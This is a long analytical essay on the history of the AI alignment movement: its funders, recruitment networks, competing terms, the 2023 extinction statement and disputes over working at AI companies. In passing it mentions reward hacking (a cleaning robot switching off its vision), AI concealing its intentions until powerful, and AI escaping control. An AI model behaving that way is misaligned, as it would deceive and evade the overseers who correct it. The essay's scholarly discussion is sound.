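For part of 2022 the groups had another very rich supporter, Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He funded a grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund. Between February and August it gave $18.7 million to AI safety recipients identified in the genealogy dataset. By a broader estimate, it gave about $32 million to AI safety. Redwood Research received $6.6 million in July.

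Some of the money reached people outside the movement. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. She said the professors treated it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the ideas behind it.

When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the Future Fund closed and some recipients had to give money back. The genealogy compares the $18.7 million with the roughly $160 million the fund had pledged, to show how much never arrived. But the fund also supported other causes, including work on pandemics, so AI safety was not due to receive all of the pledged money.

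Ahmed and her colleagues were studying the community at the time of the collapse and considered whether it might dissolve by the following year. She told Hendrix that by 2024 it was bigger than ever. This suggests that the groups did not depend on Bankman-Fried, but they may still have depended on Open Philanthropy, which kept funding them throughout. ChatGPT's release in the same month as the bankruptcy also brought new attention and donors.

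### Where the groups met their recruits

LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, were the closest thing the field had to a shared journal. Demski and Garrabrant's work on embedded agency, Christiano's account of how AI might fail gradually and Hubinger's account of Olah's views all appeared there. A regular reader of the forum would have come across three of the four main agendas, and would often have seen supporters of one criticize another in the comments.

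Value learning was more separate from the other agendas. Russell's group wrote mainly for academic conferences and trained doctoral students at Berkeley, much as Frickel and Gross would expect of a new scientific movement. Some of its members also wrote for the forum, so its students could easily discover the other agendas.

Many recruits arrived through effective altruism (EA). On the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said they typically had backgrounds in computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read blogs and a small set of books, including *Superintelligence* and introductions to EA and existential risk by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. These books gave reasons to worry about the future, but most contained little about which technical agenda was best.

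Career advice from 80,000 Hours, an EA organization, helped turn this interest into jobs. *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that 80,000 Hours publicized researchers much more than founders. It also blames EA and rationalist culture, which it says admires a lone genius more than someone who can coordinate a large team. If so, the movement recruited people who wanted to develop their own ideas, which may have helped keep the number of agendas high.

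Fellowships let newcomers try research without joining a doctoral programme. The best known is the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Its mentors have included supporters of both agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A small circle of donors with ties to EA provides much of the money for MATS and for ARENA, another training programme.

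The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Its rule of thumb for people without a track record, quoted in a discussion under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, is to offer about 70% of what they would probably earn in industry. Frickel and Gross thought people leave a research programme that can't give them a living. These grants let people stay without a university post or an employer, at least for a while, although they did not offer the security of an academic career.

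Many of the groups also worked near one another. In Berkeley, several organizations and independent researchers shared offices such as Constellation and the Lightcone Offices. Lightcone's staff closed its offices in 2023, partly because they had begun to doubt that the community they were helping to grow was doing good. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings, and says it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends or partners at other safety groups or AI companies.

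This is roughly what we would expect if alignment were one movement. Its agendas' recruitment channels overlapped, though not completely. A newcomer could learn about most of the agendas from the same website, apply to work on any of several through the same fellowship, and share an office with people who thought the newcomer had chosen the wrong one.

### Ahmed's study of the community

The most detailed outside account of these meeting places is a 2024 article in *First Monday* by Ahmed and four colleagues. They began with the FTX Future Fund's grants and asked who was doing AI safety work, then examined four areas: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and cash-prize competitions. CITP, the Princeton technology policy centre where they worked, mentions a companion project on the daily work of people in alignment.

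Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The four activities reinforced each other. A student might join a campus group, read the forums, take career advice, and eventually work at an AI company while still reading research on the same forums. Prizes brought in more people to work on the community's questions. In 2016, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it, too, would like to offer prizes for open problems, worth $5 million in total.

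*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* summarizes the study as finding that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and specialized vocabulary gave it influence but also created a risk that everyone would come to think alike.

The study supports the view that there was a single movement, but its starting point made that result more likely, because people funded by an EA donor are more likely than AI safety researchers in general to know each other and read the same websites. The study also focused mainly on what the community had in common, so it is less useful for explaining why people who met on the same forums continued to disagree. Ahmed is also a critic of the community and regards much of its concern about extinction as hype.

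She told Hendrix that even before the study, she would meet people wearing EA merchandise who said, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." If this was common, some members stayed for the community as much as for the arguments, which would help explain how groups with incompatible agendas could keep the same members. An anecdote can't show how many people felt that way, though.

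### Was the community too closed?

Critics thought these close ties had made the community insular. Campos and Schiff mention the charge that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and partly blame rationalist culture for it. David Krueger, an AI professor who works on safety, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in mainstream machine learning venues. According to Transformer, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability often rediscovered existing methods.

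The opposing argument is that informal networks are faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Formal review in computer science is also often poor, since some overworked reviewers leave the job to ChatGPT. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a new research team, said it was much easier to take on people he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

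Hobbhahn's point is a good reason to publish quickly, but it doesn't justify talking mainly to friends. Most machine learning researchers already post papers online, where anyone can read and criticize them, before formal review. Altair's point explains why people rely on their networks, but it also shows the drawback, since he saves time by not having to examine people whom nobody in the network knows.

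The community was less uniform in one respect than this criticism implies. Its members had been attacking each other's research agendas on the same websites for years, and the surveys described earlier found wide disagreement about how an AI catastrophe would happen. But they had less contact with people who thought the whole concern was misplaced, and members of a closed network can argue fiercely about solutions while rarely hearing a good case against the concern itself.

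### Did the common donor protect variety?

Open Philanthropy's 2016 and 2017 grants to MIRI are good evidence that shared concern about AI risk held these groups together. A panel that followed the reviewers' opinions would probably have rejected MIRI, but Open Philanthropy gave it more money while the foundation's own advisers were still sceptical. The foundation gave more to MIRI's rivals. In the genealogy dataset, Russell's centre received about $5.6 million in 2016, and Redwood Research, which works with existing machine learning systems, received $25.4 million between 2021 and 2023. But the foundation did not require MIRI to adopt their methods in return for funding.

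The same grants depended heavily on a few people's opinions. One favourable review contributed greatly to a decision to grant $3.75 million. Some advisers were consulted repeatedly. Amodei, who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, had also helped to assess applications to the first academic grant programme in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Researchers whose agenda did not interest these advisers had few other sources of large grants until the Survival and Flourishing Fund and governments became major funders.

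In its essay on hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy admitted that staff were often friends with possible grantees and might end up in an echo chamber. Karnofsky, who wrote the essay, lived with people who shared his interest in effective altruism. He thought the foundation would miss some of its best opportunities if it excluded friends' ideas, so it instead required staff to tell decision-makers about personal connections, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. In August 2017 the foundation stopped writing publicly about its staff's relationships with the organizations it funded, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how well these safeguards worked.

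The personal ties persisted as the field grew. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center and has hired former Coefficient Giving staff. Transformer also reports that Christiano is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. It found that people generally handled these relationships in good faith, but that the relationships at least created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

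The donor's network can also affect what counts as expert opinion. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a post about McLean's 17 interviews, objected that most of the interviewees worked for AI companies, for Open Philanthropy or for its allies and grantees. Asking only them would not reveal much about whether the foundation was funding the right mix of research.

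Open Philanthropy, the common donor, seems to have protected a variety of agendas among people who already shared its concern about AI risk. MIRI did not have to convince it that agent foundations would work, but it helped that MIRI's staff had similar values and had worried about the problem for years. A group that thought catastrophe was implausible could not have expected the same patience. Open Philanthropy also used leading figures from one agenda to judge another, so applying for money gave rivals a reason to read each other's work. Christiano and Olah had to study MIRI's papers closely enough to review them, and MIRI's senior staff spent much time explaining their research to people who expected it to fail.

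## How did the groups name a common problem without agreeing on a solution?

Frickel and Gross's fourth proposition is that a movement does better when its members present their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field. Alignment researchers also had to satisfy their allies, who wanted wording that did not commit them to a rival's agenda. The researchers renamed their problem several times, and the arguments over names were often about which work should count as part of it.

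### From friendly AI to alignment

The first name was "friendly AI". Timelines Wiki dates the earliest version of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* to April 2001, when the Singularity Institute was less than a year old and its audience was mainly transhumanists. He used the term for the study of how AI systems that plan and act in the real world could be made to benefit people without harming them. The definition didn't restrict how designers achieved this, so locking a dangerous system inside a secure computer could count as friendly AI research just as much as giving it good goals.

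By 2014 professors were taking an interest in the problem, and both MIRI and Russell wanted a new name for it. Neither liked Bostrom's "control problem", which suggested to some people a struggle with a machine that was already hostile. According to *When was the term AI alignment coined*, a discussion that includes recollections from MIRI, the institute's drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem" in an essay that month.

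It is unclear who thought of the word. People at MIRI recall that Russell suggested it, but when someone asked him at a public event, he said he had not coined it. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another online discussion, traces "value alignment" to a little-cited 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which Russell may or may not have known.

MIRI left out "value" because it did not want people to think that value learning was the whole problem. The shorter name could cover MIRI's own agenda, and later others. Christiano, who had called his subject "AI control", renamed his blog "AI Alignment" sometime between 2016 and 2018. The Alignment Forum took the name in July 2018, and OpenAI and DeepMind later used the word too. Russell never used it consistently and went back to "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

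"AI safety" has a less definite origin. In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, and Joshua Fox were already connecting the term with the established discipline of safety engineering. Outsiders understood it, which is why someone who taught undergraduates at Smith College preferred it in the discussion that traced "value alignment" to 2002.

But outsiders also understood "safety" to include many other things. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes an earlier distinction between "short-term safety" and "long-term safety". Short-term safety combined algorithmic fairness with preventing self-driving car crashes, although different people worked on each. "Long-term" implied that any risk of extinction was far away. Some researchers who rejected that assumption began to say "alignment" when they meant the danger of an AI pursuing the wrong goals.

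### What people meant by alignment

In 2018 Christiano defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Russell focused on machines whose objectives fit human preferences. MIRI often used "alignment" for all the technical work needed to get good results from a very capable AI.

These definitions give different answers in simple cases. Suppose an AI sincerely tries to help but misunderstands what its user wants. Christiano would call it aligned and treat the misunderstanding as a separate problem, whereas Russell's group saw such misunderstandings as much of the alignment problem. Or suppose an AI wants to seize power, but engineers keep it on an isolated computer where it does useful work. Christiano would call this an unaligned AI in a secure box, but MIRI would count building the box as work on alignment.

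Christiano objected that MIRI's definition excluded almost nobody. Most people in AI think their work will help AI produce good outcomes, including people who simply make it more capable. MIRI worried that researchers might fully satisfy a narrow definition and still fail to prevent a catastrophe. Both objections seem right to me as far as they go, and no single definition could have answered both.

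According to *A note on terminology*, Christiano later called his own version "intent alignment", which made it easier to tell which meaning someone had in mind.

### Is "alignment" a boundary object?

Sociologists use the term "boundary object" for something that different groups can share without agreeing about it. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early years of a zoology museum founded at Berkeley in 1908. Its first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to know how the environment affects where species live and how they evolve. He depended on amateur collectors who wanted to preserve California's wildlife, on trappers and farmers who wanted money, and on administrators who wanted the university to serve the state.

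Star and Griesemer explained the cooperation between collectors and biologists partly by what they called boundary objects, which are "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but definite enough for everyone to recognize. California was one, since the collectors' maps showed campsites and trails and the biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. The museum's store of specimens was another, because people could use it for their own purposes without agreeing on a common one. The concept of a species, which describes no individual animal exactly, and the standard forms on which collectors recorded their catches were also boundary objects.

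Standard methods were the other part of the explanation. Grinnell gave the collectors precise instructions for preserving and labelling animals, but they did not have to learn or accept his theories. Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

"Alignment" had the flexibility of a boundary object, but Star later complained in *This is Not a Boundary Object* that people had paid too much attention to flexibility. A boundary object must also suit how the groups' work and information needs fit together, and people must move back and forth between a loose shared version and more precise versions of their own.

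People in alignment moved between loose and precise versions of the term, as Christiano did when he wrote about "intent alignment" on a forum with a much broader name. But they depended less on each other's work than Grinnell and his collectors did. Grinnell needed the collectors' specimens to draw his maps, while Olah could study a neural network and MIRI could prove theorems without using each other's results. The Alignment Forum is a better candidate than the word "alignment" because it was a shared collection of arguments that each group could use for its own purposes.

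Wang argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object in government policy. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as preventing harms such as discrimination, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet one standard and fail the other. This shows only that the word was flexible. A White House executive order on AI is better evidence for Wang's claim, because people with different ideas of safety contributed to one document that covered civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons.

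The word "alignment" worked rather like the outline of California in Star and Griesemer's study of boundary objects. It named a subject on which people could run a forum and read each other's arguments without sharing a research project. Star and Griesemer found that boundary objects emerged from people working together rather than from one person's design, whereas MIRI chose its word before there was much common work for it to describe.

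### Restating the danger as accidents

In June 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, restated the concern in terms that machine learning researchers could use immediately. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and grouped five research problems by where the design had gone wrong. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices:

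- **The designers chose the wrong objective.** The robot knocks over a vase because its reward depends only on moving a box (a side effect). Or, if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
- **The objective is right but too expensive to check often.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask people about every object (scalable oversight).
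- **The objective is right but the robot learns badly.** It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or it takes habits from the office to a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christiano of Berkeley and John Schulman of OpenAI. The group included the leading figures in human feedback and interpretability. None of them worked at MIRI, but the people they thanked included Jessica Taylor of MIRI, Karnofsky and Hadfield-Menell. The grant programme that followed the Puerto Rico conference had supported Christiano.

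The paper's intended readers were wary of the subject. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described that summer's White House symposia on AI. Speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but brought up control and transparency as soon as they described their own research. They seem to have objected to talk of superintelligence more than to the technical problems.

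Amodei told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in an interview that he found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work thought-provoking, but that for now researchers should study the kinds of systems people were already building. His interest had begun with ordinary failures, such as speech recognizers that failed on accented speech and a Google photo system that labelled people of colour as gorillas. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

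Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the connection with those earlier discussions. They cited Bostrom and suggested the Berkeley group's assistance games as one approach to side effects. They also described reward hacking as a general form of "wireheading" (an AI taking over its own reward signal), which MIRI had studied. But they placed MIRI and FHI in a "futurist community" and said that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents usefully. They wrote that the risk of larger accidents was harder to judge.

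"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" left out most of what the alignment groups disagreed about. Its five problems did not depend on how sudden takeoff would be or whether AI would seek power. Someone who feared extinction could see them as early versions of the catastrophe, while someone who thought that fear absurd could see work on them as good engineering. The paper had no separate heading for MIRI's worry that a capable AI might behave well only until it could safely stop. Interpretability, or understanding what a system is doing, appeared only in a list of related topics, although Olah was one of the two lead authors.

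*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* relied on the claim that research on practical problems would be "robustly useful across a broad variety of potential risks", both near and distant. The claim is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about it when they argued about lessons from weak systems. The paper's five problems may not fully cover even accidents that have already happened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of them with real cases and found aspects of those cases that the framework did not adequately address.

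### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposes no research or policy.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that the statement had more than 350 signatures on the day it was published. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of the signatories, Amodei and Schulman, had helped write *Concrete Problems*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition" that included philosophers, climate scientists and nuclear scientists, and noted that Meta's leaders had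 not signed.

The statement was deliberately vague. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that it was short because he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies, and that a list of thirty possible interventions would have diluted the message. Few people at the leading AI companies had signed an open letter two months earlier that asked for a pause in training the largest models.

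The 2023 Statement on AI Risk does not specify how AI might cause extinction, how likely that is, or who should prevent it. Someone worried about terrorists using AI to design a virus could sign it, and so could someone worried about an AI with its own plans. Eric Horvitz signed, although in 2015 he had not expected people to lose control of AI. He may have changed his mind by 2023, but he could have signed without doing so. Company heads could also sign without saying whether they should keep building the technology they were warning about.

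The centre wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Hendrycks said many people in AI had expressed such worries only in private. A signatory later commented on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the centre's announcement on a discussion forum, that the statement had made the subject acceptable to discuss. The signatory also described showing it to business leaders and government officials. This is one supporter's impression, and ChatGPT had already changed the public debate, so it is hard to know how much difference the statement made.

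The 2023 statement fits the prediction that the coalition's joint statements would stress the danger and stay vague about the remedy. *Concrete Problems* does not fit, since it gave a detailed programme and said little about the greatest danger. However, it came from one wing of the coalition and was mainly meant to persuade outsiders. Amodei and Schulman could put their names to both because neither text explained how solving the five problems would prevent extinction.

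### What the loose words cost

A speech recognizer that fails on unfamiliar accents can be a safety problem under the definition in *Concrete Problems* if the failure does harm. A company that fixes the fault can fairly call this safety work, although it would probably have fixed it anyway to sell the product. Companies could likewise describe training on human feedback as both safety research and product development. A keyword search of one preprint server found 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was a standard way to make chatbots useful. Outsiders could tell little from the safety label about how much of this work addressed catastrophic risk.

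The founders disliked this drift. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Soares wrote that "alignment" was "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new word. He also thought people misunderstood "safety" to mean that building a harmless but useless AI would solve the problem. In a discussion under *Don't call it AI alignment*, Bensinger was willing to use "AGI existential safety" for the whole problem until someone found a better term, because it seemed to be the most popular fairly unambiguous name. He still thought "AI alignment" was a good name for the technical side, though it clashed with how Russell and Christiano used the term. A commenter on *A note on terminology* expected even "catastrophic risk" to weaken until it covered accidents that killed dozens of people.

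According to one account from its staff, MIRI wrote little for a wide audience about how it expected aligned AI to end the danger. That may be partly why many people came to regard alignment research as good in itself, without a clear idea of the plan it was supposed to serve.

Despite these drawbacks, the loose terms allowed more people to join the field. A doctoral student could work on reward hacking without having an opinion about superintelligence, much as a collector could label a mouse without having an opinion about evolution. But unlike Grinnell, who could check whether a label met his standard, the alignment coalition had no way to check whether a paper on reward hacking had made extinction less likely. The founders gained colleagues without knowing how much of the newcomers' work would help. That was probably worthwhile in 2016, when the field was small and many computer scientists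 would not discuss its main concern at all. It was less obviously worthwhile once AI companies had their own commercial reasons to do much of the same research.

### What should "AI safety" cover?

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for the broadest reasonable definition of AI safety, which covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They reject a definition limited to catastrophes, arguing that it would arbitrarily exclude much of what safety researchers already do, since work on interpretability or human feedback applies to present systems as well as future ones. They also reject a definition limited to the methods of safety engineering, because it would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

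They also expect the broad definition to reduce harm more effectively, because a field that considers every project on its merits should do better than one that rules out some projects in advance. They add that a company could use a narrow definition for "safety-washing", talking about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. They want researchers on social harms and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams.

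The argument from merit is weaker than it looks because it assumes that a field with a broad name would judge each project by how much harm it prevents. Researchers and funders might instead favour work on harms that are easy to measure now, which is one reason the founders wanted a separate field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it doesn't. Their case is strongest where small and large harms have the same cause. They point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data. An AI that hides its intentions until it is powerful may have no comparable small-scale version to study, so people who expect that kind of failure have more reason to want a narrow field.

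Governments have since changed the label without settling this argument. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and later that year its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British government said its institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech, which is nearly the opposite of what Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommended. The new American name includes neither "safety" nor "security". Both institutes were founded in 2023 and renamed after a change of government.

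## Why did they divide over working for AI companies?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI and went on building AI. Many people who shared their fear thought the companies should stop. The two sides disagreed about whether a company that builds advanced AI carefully makes a catastrophe less likely or brings it closer.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

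OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, and Musk and Sutskever had attended the Puerto Rico conference that January. They and other backers pledged $1 billion. They argued that a laboratory with no need to earn a financial return could put humanity's interests first, and they planned to share most of their research. Scott Alexander, who now writes Astral Codex Ten, objected within days that if powerful AI was hard to control, sharing it would leave everyone at the mercy of its least careful user.

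In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced its $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI already had much larger pledges, and the foundation said it expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he could influence its approach to safety. The foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who by then worked at OpenAI, were also the foundation's technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

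In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start helping if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first. A year later it set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, Olah and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 because they thought it did not take safety seriously enough, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round and Moskovitz took part, so two of the main donors to alignment research became part-owners of an AI company. Sam Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million in 2022. Christiano had written papers with Dario Amodei and had similar ideas about alignment, but when he left OpenAI at almost the same time, he founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

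In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included two directors with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had not described the dispute as one about safety, but the episode showed that insiders with formal control of an AI company could have little influence without the support of its employees and investors.

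The other event was the end of the Superalignment team. OpenAI created it in July 2023 under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had worked with Christiano on learning from human preferences. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. The team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research, much as Christiano had hoped. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

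Leike did not conclude that people worried about AI should avoid AI companies. He joined Anthropic later that month, and Sutskever founded another company, Safe Superintelligence.

### Why some people joined

The simplest argument for working at a company is that it gives researchers access to its models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers would need such systems to study those dangers. Access matters a great deal for interpretability and for training on human feedback, but hardly at all for MIRI's theorems. Outsiders can study models that developers publish in full, but these are usually weaker than the best private ones, and outsiders rarely see how a company trained them.

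Anthropic also hoped to change how its rivals behaved. *Two Anthropics*, a blog post, sets out this "race to the top" strategy, in which a careful company has to compete at the frontier or less careful ones will set the standards there. Its success lets it hire good researchers and speak to governments with authority, and rivals copy its safety practices once they see them working. There is some evidence of such copying. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. They might have done so anyway, since governments were asking for such policies then.

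The third argument is that someone else will build the technology regardless. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, relied on it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, his November 2025 explanation of why he was moving to Anthropic to help decide how its Claude models should behave. He nevertheless accepted much of the case against going. He put the probability that this technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would forbid all of them, including Anthropic, to try.

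Carlsmith thought that the benefits of advanced AI could not justify the risk, and that only the likelihood of others going ahead could. But he did not think Anthropic should therefore shut down on its own. Some competitors, he argued, intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not bring about theirs. This was his answer to an argument one might make from the prisoner's dilemma, to which people sometimes compare the AI race: each company gains by racing, although all would be better off if none did, so Anthropic should act as it wants everyone to act.

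He thought Anthropic was good for the world on balance, though he was less confident of this than he would have liked. It could do alignment research on frontier models and publish it, show people frightening behaviour in those models, and support regulation from a position of authority. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that in that case Anthropic's staff would be doing something else, perhaps something more useful. He also distrusted any story in which the company did the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

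Carlsmith thought some people could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. A new employee should by default expect to add to the company's overall effect, good or bad, but a particular job may have the opposite effect. This is plausible for a researcher whose results other companies can use, but less so for someone whose safety work mainly makes a product easier to sell. The same work often does both.

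### Why others thought it made the danger worse

Opponents replied that even a careful company adds to the competition. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and resigned in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accused the company of accelerating the race by advancing the frontier itself, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself, and helping Chinese developers, who trained their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models.

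He also described how the company's strategy had changed. At first its leaders were unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Then they wanted to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually they came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. They also dropped a commitment to pause under certain conditions even if no other company did. Each step made sense to people who believed the world was safer with Anthropic ahead. This disturbed Zarkesh because the same belief could justify almost any compromise that kept the company in front.

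Anthropic's early caution won it support from people who worried about AI, and some of its first investors thought it had promised not to push the frontier. Carlsmith thought the caution had been sincere, because the company had made sacrifices to act on it. He also thought that benefiting from a sincere intention that later gives way is different from breaking a promise. That is a fair defence of the founders' honesty, but it offers little reassurance to someone deciding whether to rely on the company's present intentions, because critics had predicted that competition would wear such intentions down.

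The company's good reputation can also help a dangerous project win support. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that it warns could escape human control, while using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. The centre had also organized the one-sentence statement that Amodei signed in 2023. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

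The signatories were another mixed coalition. Soares and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of speeding AI up. The statement is therefore good evidence that many people distrusted Anthropic's safety claims, but not that they agreed on what the company should do instead.

Conflicts of interest are the other main objection. Anthropic's employees own part of the company, which was valued at $1.5 trillion in its share sale. A commenter on Carlsmith's post asked why someone who would help judge whether a model was safe should own shares that might lose value if he warned that it wasn't. An Anthropic employee replied that equity had little effect on his own decisions and that friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more. Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now. He admitted the conflict was real, but he also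 cared about what he could donate and about his own security and family.

The employee may be right about colleagues, but someone who joins a company gets shares as well as colleagues. Zarkesh thought the deeper problem was psychological. Anthropic's staff justify their own racing by their distrust of OpenAI and other rivals, which gives them a reason to keep distrusting those companies. He wrote that he had not fully recognized his own motivated reasoning until he left. People who leave also have a reason to think badly of their old job, though Zarkesh gave Anthropic credit for its research, its work on regulation and several sacrifices, including a delay to training its next frontier model.

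Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists as a movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. The financial ties are large. Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and the company has matched some early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. Shultz (2026) complained in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the sale had made effective altruists at the company enormously rich. If they give much of that money to alignment research, groups that never worked for an AI company will also have a stake in Anthropic's share price. That would give those groups a motive to withhold criticism, although many people with ties to effective altruism criticize Anthropic in public.

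### How much depended on technical beliefs?

Whether a careful company should enter the race to build superintelligence depends partly on how hard alignment is. Suppose a catastrophe has a 40% chance of happening if a careless company wins and a 20% chance if a careful one does. A careful company with an even chance of winning reduces the overall risk from 40% to 30%, so its entry is worthwhile unless the extra competition adds more than ten percentage points of risk. But if alignment is so hard that the figures are 96% and 94%, its entry reduces the risk by only one point, and a little extra haste could cancel that. The gain is also small if alignment is so easy that a careless company would probably manage it.

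Working for an AI company therefore looks best to people who think alignment is hard but solvable by methods a company can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reached much the same conclusion about how people judge the company. If alignment mainly requires competence and real concern about safety, Anthropic could plausibly meet those requirements, but if it requires much more, "things look rather grim for everyone". Anthropic had said in 2023 that if alignment proved practically impossible, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. Its critics doubted that a company with so much to lose would recognize when that time had come.

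Beliefs about takeoff are a less reliable guide to which side people took. If AI improves gradually, companies have more time to learn from weak systems and copy each other's precautions, as the race to the top requires. If it improves suddenly, being first matters more, which is a reason to want a careful company in front, but the winner also has less time to use its lead. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long pseudonymous critique, CA23 (2026) took Anthropic's real plan to be a race to the most capable AI it could control, followed by a pause to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 estimated that this lead would be less than a month. The plan would then work only if AI could do a great deal of trustworthy alignment research in a few weeks.

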